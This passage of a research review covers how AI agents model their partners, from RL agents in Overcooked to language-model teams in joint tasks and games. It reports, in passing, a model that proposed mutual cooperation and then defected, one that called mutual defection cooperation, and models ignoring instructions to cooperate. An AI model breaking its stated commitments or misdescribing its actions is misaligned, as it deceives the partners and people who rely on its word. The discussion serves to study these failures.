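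Some of the decoded information may be incidental, however. Decoders could read a partner's speed even from the activity of agents trained with only one partner, which had no reason to learn about differences in speed. Pots fill sooner with a fast partner, and averaging an agent's activity over time makes this easy to detect. Suppose a unit is active only while a pot is full and keeps no memory of it. Its average over 100 steps is the share of time the pot was full, which depends on how fast the partner works. The record of the partner's speed would then come from the researchers' averaging rather than from the agent's memory.

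Random numbers are too weak a baseline to rule this out. A better one would average the raw observations in the same way, or count the ingredients placed and soups served so far. Decoding the hidden state at a single step would show what information the network itself retains. The decoders were also fitted and tested on the same 46 partners, so they may have learned to recognise particular partners instead of a general scale of speed. Fitting them on some partners and testing them on others would show which they learned.

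These problems affect all three kinds of agent, so they don't explain why the agents without influence encoded least. But those agents saw different evidence. The researchers switched their partner's subtask once, halfway through, so until then these agents could observe the partner's speed at only one subtask, while an agent with influence could try the partner on both. An agent with influence also assigned subtasks according to the partner's speed, so a decoder could partly infer the speed from the assignment. To separate the effect of influence from the effect of the evidence it brings, researchers could record a full agent's assignments and impose them on the partner of an agent without influence.

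### Changing the partner at step 300

In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents in 600-step episodes, with a 50% chance that the partner would change between steps 180 and 420. In the tests, which used three layouts, the partner always changed at step 300. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the opposite. The agent kept its hidden state when the partner changed.

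Soup production recovered after the partner changed. The agent had mostly assigned its first partner to ingredients, but it mostly assigned the second to serving. Its average hidden state also moved towards those seen in episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner. The agent therefore adjusted to its partner during the episode rather than relying only on an identification made at the start.

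A running average of recent work could adjust in the same way. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the partner acts at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r_t = 0.95\,r_{t-1} + 0.05\,x_t$$

If a partner that acts on a tenth of all steps replaces one that acted on half of them, the average $r$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 within 30 steps. A recurrent network can easily compute this average.

An even simpler rule, giving the partner the other job when production slows, would also have worked because the second partner's strengths were always the reverse of the first's. A second partner that was slow at both jobs would be a harder test. An agent that estimates both speeds should try the other job and then settle on the better one, while an agent that follows the simple rule would keep switching.

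### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the third experiment, the agents could not observe their partner or most of the kitchen. They received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partner worked only on ingredients, and it varied in reliability rather than speed. The six test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

Blind agents with memory and varied training partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those with one training partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The lowest score is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of its own actions, such as whether it has just put an onion in the pot.

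The other two agents both had memory, so the gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative. If a blind agent takes a bowl to the pot and gets no soup, its partner may be unreliable, and the agent should fetch more onions itself. But training with varied partners could also have taught it one cautious routine that works with everyone, such as always adding onions before fetching a bowl. An adaptive agent would handle more of the ingredients with erratic partners than with reliable ones, but an overall average can't show that difference. Mon-Williams and colleagues report no decoding results for these agents, so the evidence that they model their partners comes from their performance.

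### Is a record of work already a partner model?

A running record of how fast each job gets done could explain much of what the sighted agents did. Even a record this simple can be a partner model if it is about the partner and not only about the kitchen, because ability is a hidden property and the agent can use the record to choose actions.

Pots may fill slowly because the partner is slow, the onions are far away, or the agent is standing in the way. An agent that records only how often pots fill can't distinguish these causes, so it will make mistakes when it meets the same partner in a kitchen where the onions are closer. An agent that estimates the partner's own speed should be able to predict how quickly pots will fill there.

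*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) defines a capability as a limit on what the partner can do that stays the same from task to task, and distinguishes it from the partner's goals and preferences. In the paper's example, a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry may be unable to lift it or may have chosen to do something else.

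The method starts from a task with a known goal. It simulates how the pair would act with different sets of abilities and compares the simulations with what the pair did. The agent then uses the best estimate to plan the next task. In 225 recorded Overcooked episodes from 15 people, the participants often behaved differently from the simulated planner. The estimates improved substantially when the researchers considered several plausible ways of playing for each set of abilities instead of one.

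Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, in which an agent would start a new episode with its hidden state from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. If that state contains a reusable estimate, the agent should assign the right subtask sooner than an agent that starts afresh. Testing this across kitchens would require training one agent in several layouts, because each of their agents learned only one.

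Even a reusable estimate of the partner's speed would not represent its intention. The agent chose the partner's subtask, so it never had to work out what the partner was trying to do. Knowing the subtask also made speed easier to infer, because a partner that stands still could otherwise be slow or waiting on purpose.

### Components trained to predict the partner

Researchers can also train part of a network specifically to model the partner. ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, learned to predict agents it only watched. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar kind of prediction to help an agent act. Their method, LIAM, has an encoder that turns the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. During training, a second network uses $z_t$ to reconstruct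 what the other agent sees, $o'_t$, and does, $a'_t$. The training error over an episode of $H$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[(\hat{o}_t-o'_t)^2-\log \hat{p}(a'_t\mid z_t)\right]$$

where $\hat{o}_t$ is the reconstructed observation and $\hat{p}$ is the probability given to the action the other agent took. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder and uses $z_t$ to choose its actions. The reward doesn't adjust the encoder directly, so what $z_t$ contains depends on the prediction task.

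In one of the test games, two agents can exchange messages, and each has to reach the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour. In one episode, a red agent's embedding $z_t$ indicated blue at step 7, and the agent headed for the blue landmark. It changed course after seeing how its partner responded to further messages. On average, after ten steps, LIAM identified the agent's own colour, which only the partner could see, with over 90% accuracy.

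LIAM also earned more reward than a recurrent agent without the component in all three games Papoudakis and colleagues tried. But the other agents followed the same ten policies in training and testing, so the results don't show whether LIAM helps with unfamiliar partners.

*JaxAHT* (2026) tests an ordinary recurrent agent, LIAM, and MeLIBA with unfamiliar partners. MeLIBA also learns to infer facts about the partner from their history together. All three agents had the same basic network and amount of training. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did substantially better than the ordinary agent, and LIAM did better in one of them. Both methods brought little or no benefit in a foraging game and did markedly worse than the ordinary agent in a small version of Hanabi.

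The paper's explanation is that Overcooked partners take on distinct roles, such as carrying onions or delivering dishes, which call for very different responses. It suggests that in the other games, the ordinary agent may already have modelled its partners as well as it needed to, so the extra prediction task only interfered with learning. This is possible, but the study didn't decode partner information from the ordinary agents, so they may instead have done well without that information.

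Explicit prediction may depend on practising with varied partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* combines a prediction component with a separate program that generates practice partners. The researchers improved this program to capture a wider range of behaviour. The table gives average rewards in one kitchen with 12 partners that the agents had never met.

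| | Original practice partners | Improved practice partners |
|---|---|---|
| Without prediction | 163.3 | 181.6 |
| With prediction | 183.1 | 249.0 |

Prediction added about 20 points with the original practice partners and 67 with the improved ones. The standard errors are 9 to 12 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but prediction and improved partners seem to work better together. The benefit also depended on the kitchen. In one where the agents have to pass items to each other, the full method scored 25.4 and the best alternative 24.0, a difference well within the error.

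The researchers then set the component's output to zero in a trained agent. The agent's actions changed little while its partner was in view, but more when the partner was out of sight. The agent lost the most reward with the partners that spent the most time out of sight. General damage to the network would probably have affected the agent in both situations, so this is good evidence that it used the predictions when it couldn't see its partner. The researchers call this predicting intention, but the component learned to predict the partner's next few actions, longer-term habits and location, not its goals.

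*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agents had a component that predicted the next state of the whole kitchen, which requires anticipating both what the partner will do and how the cooking will progress. Agents without this component did worse in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they did not train with. In games with 73 people, agents with the component scored higher than agents trained with five other methods.

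The researchers could also decode whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of its own training, a rough measure of skill. They could not do so with an agent trained only with copies of itself. That agent lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the agent's actions in the same kitchen state with partners of different skill. In one example, the nearer pot held one onion and the other held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot. With a less skilled partner, it tended to fill the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. In all five kitchens, the agent's actions carried more information about the partners' true skill labels than about shuffled ones.

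This is much like a matched-cue test for ability. The current state could not explain the differences, so the agent must have used something from earlier in the episode. That could have been either an estimate of the partner's skill or a memory of the agent's own route, which may vary with the partner's skill. The researchers say that the network captures broad skill, not the intention behind particular actions.

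In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) study partners with different goals. In a foraging game, each agent earns reward for only some kinds of fruit, and some items take two agents to collect, so an agent has to decide whether its partner is likely to help. The agent sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals, and one version also has a component that predicts the partner's actions.

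The component raised the average score by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. This suggests that the component supplies information about goals when the agent can't get it directly. If agents without the component scored lower as the signal got worse, the percentages exaggerate the trend, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. The component also gave the agent a recurrent memory that the simpler version lacked, so a fairer comparison would give both versions memory and train only one to predict. The component made no clear difference in a simpler game about reaching tiles.

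Two other methods for Overcooked use more abstract descriptions of the partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a model to predict the partner's high-level intentions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that estimates which learned strategy its partner's behavior resembles and adapts as they play. The agent outperformed other methods with new partners, as long as the partners' strategies were similar to those it had learned.

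### Variety, memory and influence

Training with varied partners has the broadest support as a way to produce partner representations. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that it improved scores and made the partner's speed easier to decode. The kind of variety also matters, as it did for the landmark-covering agents.

Agents without memory also scored lower in Overcooked, although many benchmarks don't require memory. But memory and varied training partners together are not sufficient. The sequence models in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* received long histories of play and trained on data from varied partners, but often did worse than random baselines when paired with unfamiliar partners. These models learned by imitating recorded actions, so the result may not apply to agents that learn from reward.

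The findings on influence are narrower because they come from one comparison, in which the agents also saw different evidence. Agents don't need direct control over a partner's task to adapt to the partner, since Zhang and colleagues' agents adapted without it. Influence may give an agent a reason to learn about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues noticed something similar when they changed their agent's speed. If the agent waited less than two steps between actions, it learned to act in a way that didn't depend on its partner's abilities, and if it waited longer, it struggled to learn the task.

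Researchers could test whether the same conditions produce representations of intention by letting the partner choose its own subtask. Some partners would avoid serving because they were slow at it, and others because they preferred to handle ingredients. An agent that tracked only the work done would treat both kinds alike, but one that distinguished ability from intention could do the serving itself when paired with a slow partner, and ask a partner that preferred ingredients to serve when orders piled up.

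## Teams of language-model agents

An agent trained from scratch on a grid has to learn everything about its partner from reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on many descriptions of people who want things, hide things and misunderstand each other. Given a prompt in which Ben has picked up one end of a table and is looking at the front door, the model can write that he probably wants to carry it outside.

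Language-model agents are easier to ask about a partner's goal, but their answers are harder to interpret. An answer may come from a familiar story, a role label such as "helper", or the wording of the question. It may also have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers can question the agent about its partner, watch it in a joint task, or decode and alter its internal activity, and each method needs its own control.

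### Rewording the question

Suppose a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. A language model that answers "Sam thinks it's chocolate" may have inferred this from what Sam could see, or may only have learned how stories about wrong labels end. Making the bag transparent helps distinguish these explanations, because Sam can now see the popcorn but the story's wording barely changes. In 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that language models failed on trivial alterations of this kind.

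Newer models often do well on direct questions about what others think or will do. A good set of altered questions still needs some changes that reverse the correct answer, such as making a bag transparent, and some that leave it the same, such as using new names or reordering the options.

The letter used to label an action can affect whether a language model chooses it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with two actions, A and B. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better choice given their estimate of the opponent, but when B was better, they gave it a much lower probability that varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter A, not whichever action came first.

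### Stating what a partner knows and acting on it

According to *DialToM* (2026), Matthew Riemer and colleagues introduced the terms "literal" theory of mind for predicting others' behaviour and "functional" theory of mind for adapting to it in 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that correctly predicts that an opponent who always plays rock will do so again, but then plays scissors when it should play paper.

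*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures both team success and agents' understanding of what their teammates know on the same tasks. Small teams work in a simulated house, where each agent can enter only some rooms, knows some private facts and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the right place or state. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent about a teammate's knowledge, for example what state the teammate thinks the fridge is in. They also ran every task with all the private facts revealed to everyone and rejected those the agents still failed, to remove tasks that are too hard for other reasons, such as navigation.

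The table gives the average percentage of attempts in which each model completed the task or answered the belief questions correctly. For the last three models, the researchers counted some missing runs as failures.

| Model | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
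| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of the questions on average but completed only about 5% of the tasks, and no model completed any task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

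The way the hard tasks were created probably exaggerates this gap. An AI system wrote them after seeing example tasks, 90% of which leading models had failed to complete. This favours tasks that agents fail to complete, but not ones whose questions they answer incorrectly. On the standard tasks, for which models had failed 80% of the examples, the completion and question scores both averaged about 19%, and the two Gemini models scored higher on completion than on the questions. An agent can therefore complete a joint task and still misreport what its partner knows.

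The researchers audited 40 failures and traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven, an agent had a fact its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. Such an agent may have lacked a model of its partner, or it may have known what its partner was missing but planned its messages badly.

The wording of agents' private facts also provides a shortcut. These facts are meant to give agents information but not instructions for coordinating. Relaxing the check on them raised the success rate from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could follow instructions instead of working out what their partners needed.

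Researchers can also compare models' promises with their actions. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of models exchange messages and then choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one exchange, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while the other player cooperated. In a third, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models' actions differ from their words. Defection was always labeled "Option A", so some broken promises could result from a preference for that letter, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found in other models.

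Even when a model keeps its promise, the promise may not have guided its action, since the model might have cooperated anyway. Researchers could test this by replacing the promise in the transcript with a neutral sentence and checking whether the next move changes.

An agent may also understand what its partner needs and not provide it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping, and separates the ability to help from the willingness. Some models disregarded the group's results even when told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Models that understood the task helped when given tiny incentives, while models that struggled to carry it out did better with explicit protocols. A failure to help is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not model its partner.

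Recording a belief alongside each action makes the action easier to interpret. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) does this with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. It also describes earlier work on "beauty contest" games, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. In that work, frontier models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. The guess alone doesn't show whether a model predicted that others would guess low, or made a more accurate prediction but reasoned badly from it.

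But asking an agent what it believes about its partner can change how it acts. When Sobotka and colleagues put a belief about the opponent into the prompt, the models made substantially different choices but didn't consistently earn more. To learn how an agent acts without that question, a researcher should ask it in a separate copy of the conversation.

### From decoded beliefs to moves

Sobotka and colleagues compared what a decoder could read from the models' activity, what the models stated and what they did. In their main game, the opponent chooses option A with a fixed probability, which the model must estimate from past rounds. The players are opponents, but an agent with a partner would also have to make a forecast from evidence and use it to choose a move.

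Decoders trained on the models' activity were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons across three games. A decoder given only the visible game information predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well, because the strategy is close to a count of past moves. That baseline was near chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was when telling them apart took more than counting, so the models' activity contained information about the opponent's type that the models had computed.

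A player with a forecast $b$ of the opponent's next move $a'$ should choose the action with the highest expected payoff:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

Here $u(a,a')$ is the payoff for each pair of moves. Applying this rule to the decoded forecast would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice.

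Only part of this loss comes from failing to use a forecast. In the researchers' sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of all games have such a dominant action. A model that picks the other action has failed to compare payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. Scoring only the games in which the best move depends on the opponent would be a fairer test. The prompt also asked for only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and moves largely closed in games with two actions, but it reopened in games with three.

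The researchers also added the decoder's direction for a different opponent strategy to the models' activity. In the main game, this moved the models' choices closer to those they make against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, it did so for gpt-oss 20B at about the chance rate. The models seem to use the decoded direction to some extent, but their moves may also depend on information elsewhere in the network.

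Good moves don't require an accurate belief about the opponent's type either. In the hardest version, where the models had to work out the type from payoff tables, decoding was worst, but the larger models chose the best response more often than in the easier versions. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

### Changing the partner's goal while the prompt stays the same

Changing a partner's goal partway through a task can test whether an agent relies on verbal shortcuts from the prompt. Suppose the prompt calls the partner "the chef" throughout, but halfway through the episode the partner switches from cooking to washing dishes without announcing it. Only its actions reveal the new goal. An agent that follows its partner's behaviour should take over the cooking, while one that relies on the label will keep leaving it to the partner.

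Researchers would also need episodes in which the partner never changes, because some agents may switch jobs anyway. An agent that reacts only to its partner's latest action would also pass this control, so researchers should combine it with a matched-cue test.

Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that changes late in the game would be hardest to follow. Early in the game, the beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the ideal ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The opponent's first and most recent moves were also easier to decode from Llama's activity than those in between.

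### Hanabi and shared forks

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own. Teams of two to five copies of the best models averaged around 15 to 18 points out of 25, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13, and other models below 10.

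In one experiment, researchers gave Grok-3-mini a list of what each player's cards could still be, which is much of what a player needs to track what its partners know. Removing the list raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.4. When the researchers restored the list and told the model to calculate probabilities before moving, the average was 16.1. Each average comes from ten runs of a single deal, so the differences are uncertain, but the list alone didn't help much.

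Teams that mixed two language models scored higher than the weaker model's own team and lower than the stronger model's. Conventional Hanabi agents, by contrast, often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models may work well together because they learned the game's common strategies from similar text. If so, they can benefit from these shared conventions without modeling each other.

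To find out whether players read more into a hint than its literal content, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, subtract the observed failure rate from the rate that the literal content predicts:

$$\text{gap} = \text{predicted failure rate} - \text{observed failure rate}$$

If the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three of them can be played, the predicted failure rate is 5/8. If players fail less often than predicted, they must have learned something more from their partner's choice of hint. The gap (predicted minus actual failure rate) was 26.2 percentage points in pairs of people and −0.6 in simulated pairs of rule-based agents. When people played with three AI partners, the gap was 24.1 points with one that chose hints by reasoning about intent, but only 6.2 with one that did not.

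This baseline would be especially useful for teams of language models, whose messages can have a lot of literal content. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the player infers intentions. Fukushima and colleagues note that a partner who only points out playable cards also produces a positive gap, and a player can benefit by always playing the card the partner points to.

In some tasks, even modelling partners accurately is not enough. In the dining philosophers problem, agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (2026) reports that when all the agents moved simultaneously, this kind of deadlock occurred in 90% of episodes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5, 25% for GPT-5.2 and 13.3% for agents that moved at random.

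The agents did no better than chance, and often worse, possibly because they were so similar. If every agent runs the same model, they may all reach for the same fork. An agent that correctly predicts this still needs a way to decide who yields. When the agents took turns, most models succeeded, but so did random agents, so success there is not evidence of partner modelling.

Reward can also hide a complete failure to coordinate. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave agents a bonus for avoiding deadlock. With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 even though no philosopher ate.

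### Ten agents guessing one number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied whether telling agents to consider each other changes how a group coordinates. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there were.

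Identical agents can easily get stuck. If the target is 255 and ten agents all guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all then guess 26, it is 260. To succeed, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each also received a short character description. In the third condition, agents received personas and were also told to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

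To measure coordination, Riedl looked for synergy, meaning information that agents' guesses provide together but not separately. If an outcome depends on whether two coins match, for example, one coin reveals nothing about it, but both reveal it completely. One of the tests asks whether the group's current error $V_t$ predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses $X_{k,t}$ do when their contributions are added up:

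$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps each round's total but removes any lasting roles. The other reorders short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents' guesses fit together over time. Riedl also simulated baseline agents that follow the midpoint strategy without coordinating.

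All three conditions showed signs of synergy. But the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's later error better than in the shuffled data only when agents had been told to think about others ($p = 3.5\times10^{-14}$). Agents in this condition also developed the most distinct roles. Some of the evidence depends on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, one test found synergy only in this condition after correcting for the midpoint baseline ($p = 0.025$), but not after correcting for simple time trends ($p = 0.991$).

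The instruction didn't significantly change how often groups found the target. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table gives their success rates.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

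The last two columns differ only in the instruction about others. With that instruction, three of the four models did worse, though some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Besides prompting agents to consider each other, the instruction also suggested that others might be guessing higher or lower, and told agents to complement them. This nearly describes the solution, so the distinct roles could come from following the instruction. A useful control would tell agents to guess consistently above or below the midpoint, depending on their persona, without mentioning other agents.

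The agents saw only the group's result, so they couldn't have learned what any particular partner was doing. At most, they could model the rest of the group as a whole. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in simple systems.

What an agent writes about the others in its reasoning may have little effect on its guess. One agent noted that others might guess 4 or 5, or 7 or 8, then stuck with 6 as the most efficient guess. Qwen3 often got caught in loops. In one case, after learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it reread the instructions because it failed to recognise that the other agents' guesses had changed. In other cases it considered this but still couldn't settle on a number. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

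### Partners that respond to the agent

Most of these tests concern what a partner knows or will do next. In the June 2026 position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, including several Google DeepMind researchers, argue that this is not enough once the partner also adapts to the agent. They use "solipsistic" to describe an approach that trains and tests an AI as if the world did not respond to it.

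In the standard model of a single learner, the next state $s'$ depends on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. When others notice an AI's policy $\pi$ and adapt to it, the probabilities change:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)\neq P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Trivedi and colleagues imagine reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every system has done its own job well. They call such optimisation "self-undermining", because the harder an AI exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change it. On this view, cooperation is the process by which everyone involved settles on one of several possible arrangements, so an AI can't master it alone on fixed tasks.

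Trivedi and colleagues argue that a more capable AI would still struggle to predict how others will adapt, because its deployment creates situations with no precedent, people may change their behaviour in response to the prediction, and there are too many combinations of actors to model. An agent that models its partner's model of itself must also stop at some level of recursion, where it again treats the partner as fixed. Even perfect prediction would not give the people affected a way to challenge the result.

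Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that developers can train AI to cooperate. They reply that such training uses a fixed body of human feedback, while people and other systems will find and exploit the trained model's habits. They argue that competition can weed out uncooperative systems only through repeated dealings with identifiable partners, which AI systems often lack. Others might prefer a single well-aligned system because groups can collude or deadlock, but Trivedi and colleagues point out that it would still have to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms. They doubt that existing laws are sufficient, because a capable system could find gaps faster than regulators close them.

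The argument is most convincing where interests partly conflict, as between diners and restaurants. In a team with one shared reward, a partner that notices another agent's habit can use it. The blind agents in Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, for example, succeeded because they were predictable.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cooperate better. Trivedi and colleagues cite language models that retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games, and argue that if scale were enough, such failures should become less common as models become more capable. Ramesh and colleagues found that mixed teams did better at Hanabi as their members became more capable. However, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that stronger models sometimes helped less. Hanabi players share a goal, so the two results may reflect different abilities.

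Trivedi and colleagues recommend tests in which the other participants change their behaviour in response to the AI. In the kitchen example, the chef could start washing dishes because the agent had let them pile up. An agent that only predicts the chef's next job might then leave even more, while one that understood why the chef had switched could wash some itself so the chef could return to cooking.
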